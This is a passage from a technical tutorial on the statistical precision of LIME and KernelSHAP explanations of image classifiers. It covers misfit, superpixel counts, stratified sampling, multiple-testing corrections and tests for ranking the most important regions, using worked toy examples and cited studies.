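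7. For a few photographs, repeat the whole run with a different seed. About 95 per cent of the coefficients should differ by less than 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 × √2. If many differ by more, the standard errors are too small, and the first things to check are the penalty, the weights and any automatic selection of features.

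## How do the classifier's complexity and the number of superpixels affect the estimates?

The number of masks a photograph needs depends on the size of the misfit, which is how far the network's output departs from additivity over that photograph's masks. A network with many layers or parameters may have a larger misfit than a small one, but not necessarily.

### Additivity

An output is additive if each superpixel changes it by the same amount regardless of which others are visible. The toy classifier's output would be additive without its 0.60ABC term. When the output is additive, the misfit is zero, and Mayer and Wüthrich show that KernelSHAP is exact once the masks have full rank, meaning they provide enough independent equations to determine every coefficient. For 60 superpixels, 59 suitable masks are enough, because the coefficients' required total provides the last equation.

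The number of masks needed does not depend on how many parameters the classifier has. A network with a billion parameters could be additive over the masks of one photograph, and those 59 masks would then be enough. The toy classifier's formula contains only four numbers, but its misfit has a standard deviation of 0.15.

Additivity also depends on which output the user explains. Suppose a classifier's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are −4 with two superpixels hidden, and revealing each superpixel adds 2. The probability is then 0.02 with neither visible, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. Revealing both raises the probability by 0.28 more than the sum of their separate effects, so an additive model misfits the probability even though it fits the log odds exactly.

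Musco and Witter found on tabular data that the errors of all the regression-based methods they tried increased with γ, the ratio of the output the fit misses to the output it captures. For a single LIME explanation, R² provides similar information. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies LIME with up to 150 superpixels to networks that predict how authentic people judge an image to be. It calculates the surrogate's fit for each image and takes it into account when interpreting the coefficients.

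### A detector that needs several superpixels at once

An extreme case shows how quickly interactions can make estimation harder. Suppose the output is 1 if p particular superpixels are all visible and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, LIME's target values follow from two means, as they did for the toy classifier. The overall mean is 1/2^p, because p coin tosses all have to come up heads. If one of the p superpixels is already visible, the mean is 1/2^(p−1). Therefore

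coefficient = 2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

Garreau and Mardaoui derived this result for a detector of bright pixels. If all the pixels lie in one superpixel, its coefficient is 1. If even a few lie in a second superpixel, both coefficients are 0.50.

The standard error follows from the misfit. The outputs have variance 1/2^p − 1/4^p. The surrogate accounts for a quarter of each squared coefficient, which comes to p/4^p for all p superpixels, and the misfit is what remains:

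variance of misfit = (2^p − 1 − p) / 4^p

With equal weights, the standard error is twice the misfit's standard deviation divided by √n. Dividing the coefficient by it gives

coefficient / standard error = √( n / (2^p − 1 − p) )

The toy classifier's interaction is a detector with p = 3, multiplied by 0.60. C affects the output only through this interaction, so its ratio is √(n/4), or 5 with 100 masks. A also has an additive effect of 0.20, which increases its coefficient but not the misfit, so its ratio is 11.7.

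The ratio reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, when n is 3.84 × (2^p − 1 − p). The table compares this with SHAP values estimated from random orders. By symmetry, each of the p superpixels completes the detector in one order out of p, so its SHAP value is 1/p. Its ratio is √(m/(p − 1)) for m orders, and each order takes 59 masked images if the photograph has 60 superpixels.

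| p | LIME coefficient | R² | Masks for LIME | SHAP value | Masked images for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.20 | 940 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.01 | 3,900 | 0.10 | 2,070 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 0.0005 | 126,000 | 0.07 | 3,190 |

LIME is more efficient than SHAP for the smallest detector but soon becomes impractical as the detector grows. LIME shows or hides each superpixel by a coin toss, so all ten superpixels of a larger detector are visible in only one of 1,024 masks on average. SHAP reveals the superpixels one at a time in a random order until the whole image is visible, so the detector responds at some point in every order.

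The LIME figures assume independent fair coin tosses, equal weights, no ridge penalty and many more masks than superpixels. With 60 superpixels, correcting for the small sample raises the number of masks needed for p = 5 from 100 to about 160. The figures also assume that the detector never responds to an incomplete set, whereas real classifiers usually lose confidence more gradually. The mask counts give a typical ratio of 1.96, so about half of runs would fall short of it. Reaching it in 80 per cent of runs takes about twice as many masks.

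The normal approximation is also poor here. With p = 10 and 3,900 masks, the detector responds about four times on average. In about 2 per cent of runs it never responds, and the program returns a coefficient of zero and a standard error of zero for every superpixel. If it responds four times, the ten relevant superpixels are visible every time, and each of the 50 irrelevant ones has a one in sixteen chance of being visible every time. About three irrelevant superpixels will therefore get coefficients roughly as large as those of the relevant ones.

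### Which interactions cause errors in SHAP?

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends KernelSHAP by adding interactions to the surrogate, then dividing each interaction's fitted coefficient equally among its members. If the surrogate for the toy classifier includes ABC, the fit returns 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.60 for ABC. Adding a third of 0.60 to each member's own coefficient gives the exact SHAP values of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

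They also proved that KernelSHAP with paired masks (each mask together with its complement) gives the same SHAP values as a surrogate that includes every interaction between two superpixels. This holds for any classifier, provided that both methods use the same pairs and there are enough pairs to fit the larger surrogate. So for paired KernelSHAP, the complexity that matters is the part of the output that requires interactions among three or more superpixels.

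Modelling those larger interactions directly takes many masks, because a surrogate for 60 superpixels with all interactions of up to three has 36,050 coefficients and needs more masks than coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues tested 15 classifiers and artificial functions. These included a ResNet18 network with 14 superpixels and vision transformers, which process an image as patches, with 9 and 16 regions. Including interactions of three improved on paired KernelSHAP, but the gains were modest with 60 or more features because only a few such interactions could be added. The improvement suggests that interactions of three or more contribute to the errors. However, the image tests used far fewer regions than a typical LIME segmentation.

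### What happens as the number of superpixels grows

The number of superpixels, d, affects the estimates indirectly, by changing what the masked images look like and how large the coefficients are. With equal weights, d does not appear in the formula for the large-sample standard error.

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) examines LIME's masked images. LIME keeps each superpixel with probability one half, so the visible share of the image stays closer to half as the number of superpixels, d, increases. With 50 superpixels, about one mask in 6,000 shows at least three quarters of them, and with 200, fewer than one in a trillion does. If the classifier no longer recognises the object when half the image is missing, nearly all its outputs are close to zero and the regression has little variation to fit.

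When the classifier's outputs vary little, the confidence intervals become narrower, because with equal weights a standard error cannot exceed twice the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, apart from the small-sample correction. But the coefficients also shrink, and they can shrink faster. If the largest coefficient is 0.0005, for example, an interval of ±0.001 is too wide to distinguish any coefficient from zero.

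Rashid and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a photograph of a hyena that the classifier recognised with 99.46 per cent probability. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and averaged ten LIME runs for each. With more superpixels, the classifier's outputs covered a smaller range and the coefficients became smaller and more alike. They repeated the comparison on 150 ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 masks per run and adjusting quickshift to produce each number of superpixels. Standard LIME returned nearly uniform coefficients for some photographs, whose outputs covered little of the range between zero and the original probability.

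Their remedy, stratified sampling, first draws a probability q between 0 and 1 for each mask and then keeps each superpixel with probability q. Every number of visible superpixels, from 0 to d, becomes equally likely. To avoid changing the target values, the program multiplies the weight of a mask with s visible superpixels by

(d + 1) × C(d, s) / 2^d

With this method, the outputs covered a wider range, the coefficients varied more between superpixels, and R² was higher on average. In the hyena photograph, the same area stood out in all four segmentations.

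These improvements are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. The correction gives nearly intact images almost no weight. For 50 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a mask that shows 45 of them by about one ten-millionth. Most of the masks therefore contribute little to the fit. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 stratified masks are equivalent to about 250 equally weighted ones for 50 superpixels and about 125 for 200. A surrogate with 201 coefficients can reproduce 125 outputs almost perfectly even if they are random. Overfitting could therefore explain some of the increase in R², and noisier coefficients also vary more from one superpixel to the next. The wider range of outputs results directly from including nearly intact images.

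Stratified sampling can still reduce the error if the classifier needs most of the image. For an all-or-nothing detector and a photograph with 60 superpixels, stratified sampling lowers the variance if the detector needs more than about 18 superpixels and raises it otherwise. Comparing both methods' estimates with those from a very long run would show which method is more accurate for real photographs. Making nearly intact images count for more requires changing the weights, for example to SHAP's, but this also changes the values being estimated.

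### Fine location or precise coefficients

Smaller superpixels can locate an important region more exactly, but they make its coefficients harder to estimate. Suppose a dog's face covers 5 of 50 superpixels, 10 of 100 or 20 of 200. If the classifier responds only when the whole face is visible, the number of masks LIME requires rises from 100 to 3,900 and then to about four million. If the parts of the face instead contribute additively, each coefficient is halved when its superpixel is split in two. If interactions elsewhere in the image keep the misfit the same, the standard error does not change, and the same relative precision requires four times as many masks.

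Adding up the coefficients of the small superpixels does not restore the lost precision for the all-or-nothing detector. The coefficients' errors rise and fall together because they all depend on the few masks that show the whole face. Masks that keep or hide the face as one unit work much better, since the face's coefficient is then 1. One approach is to start with a coarse segmentation and subdivide only the regions that matter. Subdividing changes the values being estimated, however, so the intervals for the finer coefficients should come from masks drawn afterward.

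*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reports that, on scanned documents, segmentation affected the consistency of repeated LIME runs more than any other setting. Superpixel algorithms broke text and layout into many irregular fragments, while segmentations designed for documents usually produced fewer, more meaningful regions and more reliable estimates. The number and kind of regions changed together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of number.

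### Surrogates with only a few coefficients

A sparse surrogate keeps a few superpixels and sets the coefficients of the others to zero, which can help when there are few masks. With 100 masks, fitting 60 coefficients inflates the standard errors by about 60 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for ten. But the effects of the omitted superpixels become part of the misfit. If LIME leaves C out of the toy classifier's surrogate, A's standard error with 100 masks rises from 0.030 to 0.034. A's target value remains 0.35 because equal weights and independent coin tosses make the superpixels uncorrelated.

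A more serious problem arises when the program uses the same masks to choose the superpixels and to estimate their coefficients. If all 60 superpixels have a target value of zero, the five largest estimates will still average about 1.8 standard errors above zero, because the program picked the largest. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this selection and are centred too far from zero. Choosing the superpixels with one half of the masks and estimating their coefficients with the other half avoids the bias, but makes the standard errors about 40 per cent larger.

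LIME's choice of features also varies between runs. When Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from tabular breast cancer data, keeping five features each time, only three features appeared consistently. A superpixel that narrowly makes the selection might have a coefficient of 0.05 in one run and exactly zero in the next. The final regression gives it a standard error only in the runs that select it, so that error leaves out the variation caused by selection. Repeating the entire procedure, including the selection, shows the full variation.

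In KernelSHAP, selection also changes the target values of the remaining coefficients, because they must still add up to the same total. If the program keeps only A and B in the toy example, their coefficients must add up to 0.90. C's 0.20 is divided equally between them, so their target values rise from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.40. More masks will not remove this error, which is another reason to turn off KernelExplainer's default selection.

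### Depth, architecture and robust training

There is little direct evidence on how a network's design affects the precision of its coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui compared several networks in 2021, but their aim was to check how often LIME's top five superpixels matched those from a linear approximation of the network. They based this approximation on the network's average gradient between the replacement image and the photograph. They used 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger ones from an ImageNet competition.

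| Network | Layers | Parameters | Jaccard index, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 1 | 330,000 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 4 | 1 million | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 8 | 600,000 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 12 | 550,000 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 88 | 3.5 million | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 121 | 8.0 million | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 159 | 23.9 million | 0.35 |

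Agreement declined with depth, even among the VGG-like networks, where the deeper networks had fewer parameters. This fits the argument that size alone is a poor guide. Deeper networks may be less linear, but the table does not establish that their LIME coefficients have larger standard errors. Random masks could explain some of the disagreement, and the networks also differed in accuracy.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They removed square patches from ImageNet photographs by blacking them out for the ResNet and omitting them from the transformer's input. With a quarter of the image removed, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to what remained, and it often predicted classes such as "maze" or "crossword puzzle". The transformer's prediction usually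 stayed the same or changed to a related class. Training the ResNet on images with half their patches missing made its predictions much more stable.

LIME normally hides about half the image, so the two networks would produce very different outputs for its masks. This does not show which network has the smaller misfit, because a probability that stays near 1 when half the image is missing gives the regression as little variation to fit as one that stays near 0. The main comparison also changed both the network and the removal method, so it cannot separate their effects.

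Transformers may be especially difficult to explain with additive scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a simplified transformer cannot represent an additive function of its inputs, except in trivial cases. The attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that add up to 1. If the input is a single word repeated, the average is the same however many times the word appears, whereas an additive model would add the word's score each time. The proof leaves out position information, and the experiments used text.

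*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* disputes that this applies to images. Vision transformers add position information to each patch, so two identical inputs are very unlikely. This weakens the argument from repeated inputs, but it does not show that vision transformers are additive. Either way, the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the misfit for a given photograph. The theorem by Leemann and colleagues does not establish that size, and a function that is not exactly additive can still be very close to additive.

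Exact SHAP values would allow a direct measurement, but they require every mask. According to *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), a vision transformer typically divides an image into 196 patches, which is far too many. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) therefore groups the 144 patches of one such network into 9 or 16 blocks. This leaves out interactions between patches in the same block, so results for 16 blocks could understate the misfit for individual patches.

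The evidence on robust training is also indirect. Bansal and colleagues (2020) found that explanations of classifiers trained to withstand small changes to pixels were less sensitive to the explanation method's settings. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that interactions of different sizes behaved quite differently in standard networks and in adversarially trained ones, which are trained on images altered to mislead them. A smaller misfit could connect the two findings, but neither study measured it.

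None of these comparisons reports standard errors for different architectures with the same photographs, segmentation and replacement. A user choosing between two networks can make that comparison by running both on the same masked images and calculating the standard deviation of the residuals for each. With equal weights, a network with twice the residual standard deviation needs four times as many masks for intervals of the same width.

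## When is a coefficient statistically significant?

The usual null hypothesis is that a coefficient's target value is zero. A coefficient is significant at the 5 per cent level if its z, the estimate divided by its standard error, exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. In the toy run with equal weights and 100 masks, A's estimate of 0.33 has a z of 11, so it is significant, while D's estimate of 0.04 has a z of 1.33, so it is not. Both results are correct, since A's target value is 0.35 and D's is 0.

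The null hypothesis concerns a superpixel's target value, which can be nonzero even if the classifier ignores the superpixel. For example, with LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25, D's target value is 0.013 and its standard error is about 0.39/√n. D's coefficient is therefore significant in half of all runs with about 3,400 masks, and in 80 per cent of runs with about 6,900. Garreau and Mardaoui also point out that an important region can have a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks much like the original. Tests of whether a region matters to the classifier therefore need other null hypotheses.

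### Significance and effect size

Suppose a superpixel's target value is 0.001, far too small to interest anyone. With the toy classifier's standard error of 0.3/√n, z reaches 1.96 when

n = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.001)² ≈ 346,000

At 1,000 images per second, this takes less than six minutes. Few superpixels in a real photograph are likely to have a target value of exactly zero, so a user with enough computing time could make almost all of their coefficients significant.

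A minimum effect size prevents this. Before the run, the user chooses how large a coefficient must be to matter, say 0.05, and counts a superpixel as important only if its whole confidence interval lies beyond that value. A's interval, from 0.27 to 0.39, meets this condition. A superpixel with a target value of 0.001 would almost never meet it, however many masks were used. The user can also call a superpixel negligible if its whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, a conclusion that a non-significant result alone does not support. D's interval after 100 masks runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so D could still matter. With 1,000 masks, the interval would extend only 0.019 to either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would show that D is negligible.

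A coefficient's noise floor is the amount it typically changes between runs that differ only in their seed. It helps show whether a change of settings has moved the coefficient. For the toy classifier with 100 masks, the coefficient differs by more than 0.029 in half of all pairs of such runs.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured such a noise floor for tabular data. Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, Patel then replaced each person's exact age with a representative value for their age bracket, using six bracketing schemes. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people before and after the replacement and compared the change in age's coefficient with the noise floor.

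KernelSHAP's coefficient moved by more than its floor under all six schemes, and every result was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the mildest case, however, the typical movement was 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. The three most important features typically stayed the same under every scheme. Patel writes that significance is easy to reach here because 120 paired comparisons with consistent results can detect even tiny differences. The coarsest scheme had a more substantial effect, moving age's coefficient by about 5 per cent of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

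Five of the six LIME results were significant, but in three of those five the movement was significantly smaller than the noise floor, so the p-values alone would be misleading. These three results do not show that the brackets had no effect, because the explanations before and after used the same random draws, while the noise floor compared explanations from different draws.

Patel's method also applies to photographs, although the figures may not. A noise floor shrinks as the number of masks grows, just as the standard error does, so it cannot replace a minimum effect size.

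### Testing many superpixels at once

If a photograph has 100 irrelevant superpixels, about five will appear significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. If their errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 99.4 per cent. The same problem occurs in any large set of tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports more than 30 uncorrected tests in a study of text, and two had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two, so the study reports corrected counts in its main results.

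The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 superpixels, each p-value has to be below 0.0005, which raises the cut-off for z from 1.96 to 3.48. The probability of any false positives is then at most 5 per cent, regardless of how the errors are correlated. But a superpixel needs about 3.2 times as many masks to reach the higher cut-off. The correction also needs a reasonably large n, because it relies on the far tail of the normal distribution, where the approximation is least accurate.

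Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many significant coefficients. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/d, the next with 0.05/(d − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose a short run of 40 masks on the toy photograph has a standard error of 0.05.

| Superpixel | Estimate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
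|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | below 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.24 | below 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

C is significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's. Patel chose Holm's method because it does not require independent tests.

Someone who wants a map of probably relevant regions may accept a few false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the coefficients declared significant. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/d, then declares the coefficients with the k smallest p-values significant. With 100 superpixels, at least ten coefficients are significant if the tenth smallest p-value is at most 0.005, which corresponds to a z of 2.81. The limit is guaranteed when the tests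 are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. KernelSHAP's errors always sum to zero, so some must be negatively correlated, although this effect alone is slight when there are many superpixels.

### Testing only the top five

LIME users usually see only the top few superpixels, and Rashid and colleagues note that LIME has no rule for how many to show. If a user tests only the five superpixels shown, correcting for five tests is not enough, because those five were selected from all the superpixels for their large coefficients.

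Correcting for only five tests is too weak, because the program compared all the coefficients to find the five largest. Suppose all 60 superpixels in a photograph are irrelevant. Correcting for five tests sets the cut-off for z at 2.58. The probability that at least one of the 60 exceeds it is 26 per cent, and any that does will be among the top five. Correcting for all 60 raises the cut-off to 3.34 and reduces the probability to 2.5 per cent.

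The user can instead choose the five superpixels with half of the masks and test them with the other half, which requires a correction for only five tests. Testing with half the masks makes the standard errors larger, so a coefficient would have to reach 3.64 full-sample standard errors to pass, compared with 3.34 under the correction for all 60 superpixels. Splitting is therefore slightly less sensitive in this case.

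Selective inference uses all the masks and adjusts the p-value for the selection. Suppose a user tests a superpixel only if its z is above 1.5, and one has a z of 2.0. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.023. But 34 per cent of the irrelevant superpixels with a z above 1.5 also have a z above 2.0, so the adjusted p-value is 0.34. When a program selects the five largest coefficients, the sixth-largest replaces 1.5 as the threshold.

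*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image patches. The networks it studies give each patch of a microscope slide an attention score, and pathologists may read a high score as a sign of a tumour. The test compares a high-scoring patch with a similar patch from normal tissue. In simulations with a threshold that only one normal patch in 10,000 would exceed, tests that ignored how the patch was selected produced far more than 5 per cent false positives. A Bonferroni correction rejected almost nothing, while selective inference kept the error rate close to 5 per cent. With looser thresholds, ignoring the selection made little difference.

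Hashimoto and colleagues' test uses attention scores rather than LIME or SHAP coefficients. They use the score only to select a patch, and a separate measure to decide whether it is abnormal. When the top five LIME coefficients are tested, the same values are used both to select the features and to judge their significance, so the selection causes a stronger bias. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) develops selective inference for features chosen by their Shapley values, but for regression models rather than image classifiers.

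### Comparing two superpixels

To find out whether A matters more than B, one tests the difference between their coefficients. For LIME with equal weights and 100 masks, estimates equal to the target values would give intervals of 0.29 to 0.41 for A and 0.19 to 0.31 for B. The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant.

The standard error of a difference depends on how the two errors move together:

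standard error of difference = √( V_AA + V_BB − 2V_AB )

Here V_AA and V_BB are the variances of the two coefficients and V_AB is their covariance, all from the sandwich formula. In the toy example, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0009 + 0.0009 − 0.0009) = 0.030, the same as for A alone. The difference of 0.10 has a z of 3.3 and a p-value of 0.0009.

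Two 95 per cent intervals that do not overlap always indicate a significant difference, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors. If the intervals overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. This is one reason the overlap index of Visani and colleagues is a weak test of whether coefficients are equal.

For SHAP, the errors of two coefficients can be negatively correlated, because KernelSHAP's coefficients must add up to a fixed total and an overestimate for one superpixel requires an underestimate elsewhere. In the toy example, the errors of A and B have a correlation of −0.41. With 100 masks, the standard error of their difference is 0.086, compared with 0.051 for A alone, so the difference of 0.10 is not significant. The formulas for KernelSHAP's standard errors also give the covariance. Covert and Lee illustrate the joint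 uncertainty of two SHAP values with a confidence ellipse.

*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) presents a sampling method for such comparisons. Each round draws a random set of superpixels and measures how much the output changes when each superpixel is included in the set rather than left out. This takes d + 1 classifier runs. Because every superpixel is measured against the same set, a set that gives one superpixel an unusually high value often does the same for others, and these errors partly cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from another. Random orders have the opposite effect on the toy classifier, because only the last of A, B and C to appear receives the extra 0.60, so when A receives it, B does not.

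The table compares the methods for about 100 masked images.

| Method | Standard error of A | Standard error of A − B | z for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.030 | 0.030 | 3.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.051 | 0.086 | 1.2 |
| KernelSHAP, paired masks | 0.023 | 0.038 | 2.6 |
| Random orders | 0.049 | 0.085 | 1.2 |
| Shared random sets | 0.063 | 0.055 | 1.8 |

Shared sets are worse than random orders for estimating A but better for comparing A with B. Kolpaczki and colleagues likewise found in experiments that the best methods for estimating all the SHAP values were not always the best for identifying the largest ones.

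### Testing a ranking

A user who picks out the most important superpixel has compared it with all the others and chosen it after seeing the results. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests that account for both. The retrospective test applies to a finished explanation.

1. Sort the estimates from largest to smallest. Let x₁ be the largest and σ₁ its standard error.

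2. For each other superpixel j, calculate the p-value of the null hypothesis that j's target value is at least as large as the leader's:

   p = [ 1 − Φ((x₁ − m)/s) ] / [ 1 − Φ((t − m)/s) ]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, m = (σⱼ²x₁ + σ₁²xⱼ)/(σ₁² + σⱼ²), and s = σ₁²/√(σ₁² + σⱼ²). The threshold t is the greater of m and the largest remaining estimate. The denominator corrects for choosing the leader after seeing the data.

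3. Take the largest of these p-values. If it is at most 0.05, the top rank is verified.

4. Set the leader aside and repeat the test for second place, continuing until a test fails.

If the toy classifier's LIME estimates equal the target values and have standard errors of 0.030, then m is 0.30 and s is 0.021 for the comparison of A and B. The p-value is 0.009/0.5 = 0.018. The p-values for A against C and D are much smaller, so the test verifies that A ranks first. B's lead over C is 0.10, the same as A's lead over B, so its p-value is also 0.018. The p-value for C's lead over D is 0.0004, so the test verifies the whole ranking.

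A variant of the test checks whether the top K superpixels are the correct ones, regardless of their order. The user fixes K in advance, and each of the K must pass the test against every superpixel outside the group.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried both tests on small neural networks and five tabular datasets. They chose 30 inputs from each dataset and explained each input 50 times with KernelSHAP and 50 times with random orders. Since the exact SHAP values were unknown, they took the most frequent result as the correct one. The highest error rate for any input was 4 per cent at the 5 per cent level, 8 per cent at the 10 per cent level and 12 per cent at the 20 per cent level, so the error rate never exceeded the set level.

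These rates are low partly because a run that verified nothing counted as free of errors. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, the median number of verified ranks was one. For more than 25 per cent of inputs, the test could not verify even the top feature at the 5 per cent level. KernelSHAP's default number of masks was therefore often too small to establish which feature mattered most, even though the dataset has only a third as many features as a typical photograph has superpixels.

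The test also assumes that the errors are independent. For the toy classifier, this assumption makes the test too strict with LIME and too lenient with KernelSHAP, where it would use 0.072 as the standard error of A − B instead of 0.086. Goldwasser and Hooker describe the correlation between errors in KernelSHAP as mild, and their error rates support this for their data. They considered a version of the test that allows for correlation but left it out because it needs an assumption that users cannot check.

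If the order remains uncertain after testing, one can report a range of ranks for each feature. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) constructs ranges that are all correct together with a stated probability. They remain valid if the user then picks the top few features, but they can be wide. With KernelSHAP and 100 unpaired masks, comparing all six pairs of toy superpixels by Holm's method would show only that D ranks fourth, so A, B and C could each be first, second or third. In Goldwasser and Hooker's comparison on German Credit, their test tended to verify more ranks than this approach.

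### Stopping at the first significant result

Adding masks until the result becomes significant, and then stopping, raises the false positive rate because each test is another opportunity for a false positive. Suppose A and B had the same target value, and a user tested their difference after every 100 masks up to 1,000. Each test on its own has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, but the chance that at least one of the ten is significant is about 19 per cent. With no limit on the number of masks, a false positive would eventually be certain.

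The simplest remedy is to plan the checks in advance and raise the cut-off. For ten equally spaced checks, a cut-off of 2.56 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent. Clinical trials use such designs, and Goldwasser and Hooker suggest applying them to rankings in future work.

Their own sequential test is based on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch of masks, the program calculates how much more likely the data would be if the true difference were equal to the observed one than if it were zero. For the leader and the runner-up, the ratio is

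T = exp(z²/2) / (2Φ(z))

where z is their difference divided by its standard error. The program verifies the leader once T reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false positive and β that of missing a real difference. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the limit is 16. After 100 masks, the toy classifier's A and B have a z of 2.36 (treating their errors as independent), so T is 8.1 and the program continues. If the estimates stayed the same, T would reach 16 after about 125 masks.

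A ratio of 16 always corresponds to a z of 2.63, and if two superpixels are exactly tied, z will eventually cross any fixed cut-off. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore cannot be strictly right that this test is valid after any number of masks. Wald's guarantee applies when the user specifies the size of the difference beforehand, whereas this ratio uses the difference just observed. A cut-off of 2.63 is high enough for about 15 equally spaced checks, but the program in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments could make up to 50.

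Their other method, resampling, discards data instead of raising the cut-off. If the test cannot separate superpixels i and j, the program throws away the samples for both and estimates how many new ones each needs:

n = (1.96 / observed difference)² × (vᵢ + vⱼ)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the variances of single contributions. For A and B in the toy example, with SHAP values of 0.40 and 0.30 and variances of 0.08, the result is 62 contributions each. This works for methods that estimate each superpixel separately, but KernelSHAP uses the same masks for all superpixels, so the program would have to discard everything.

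Fresh data make the new test independent of the failed one, but each test still adds to the chance of a false positive. If two superpixels are tied, three independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive. In the experiments, the highest error rates for resampling were exactly 10 per cent at the 10 per cent level and 20 per cent at the 20 per cent level. The sequential test made fewer errors but could rarely verify the order of the top five features within 50,000 masks. These results exclude inputs for which a method failed to finish in more than a tenth of runs, which would often rule out near-ties, where errors are most likely.

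S-LIME increases the number of samples, n, until LIME selects features in a stable order. Goldwasser and Hooker adapted it by dividing its significance level by 2K, where K is the number of features selected. At the 20 per cent significance level, the highest error rate was 8 per cent. On two datasets, the adapted method could not determine the top five features within 100,000 samples.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the target value at once with a stated probability. The user can then check as often as desired and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for experiments on the inner workings of networks, where researchers may look at the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 interventions. For an average of n independent values between 0 and 1, its simplest version extends

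√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), with δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

to either side at the 95 per cent level. With n = 1,000, this is 0.095, three times the half-width of the widest possible ordinary interval. A SHAP value estimated from random orders is an average of contributions between −1 and 1, so both figures double. The freedom to stop at any time is therefore expensive in this version, and a few planned checks will usually require far fewer masks.

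### Finding the top few in a photograph

Exact ties make ranking impossible, and near-ties make it expensive. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance. Their program returns k features whose SHAP values are all no more than ε below the true kth largest. It calculates an interval for each feature at a Bonferroni-corrected level and stops when

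highest upper limit outside the top k − lowest lower limit inside it ≤ ε

Suppose a user wants the top two superpixels of the toy photograph with a tolerance of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. If the estimates match the SHAP values, the rule is satisfied after about 165 random orders, because B leads C by 0.10. Narrowing every interval to a total width of 0.01 would take about 20,000 orders. In tests on credit data, the method needed about a fifth as many samples on average as the usual approach. However, its intervals are designed for a fixed sample size, so checking them repeatedly can push the failure rate above the stated level.

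Kolpaczki and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to explanations of ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet18, a convolutional network. They divided each photograph into 14 regions and looked for the top five with a tolerance of 0.0005 and 99 per cent confidence. The table shows the average number of classifier runs.

| Method | Classifier runs |
|---|---|
| Shared random sets, focused on the two regions hardest to separate | 108,000 |
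| SHAP@k with random orders | 136,000 |
| Shared random sets, focused on several uncertain pairs | 262,000 |
| Shared random sets for all regions | 579,000 |

The averages are uncertain, with standard errors between about 29 and 56 per cent, because some photographs were much harder than others. Even the lowest average is more than six times 16,384, the number of possible masks for 14 regions. Running every mask once would have given the exact top five with less computation. With 60 superpixels, running every mask is impossible. If the fifth and sixth coefficients are almost equal, it is better to report them as tied than to keep adding masks until one ranks higher.

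## Can a test show that an image region matters to the classifier?

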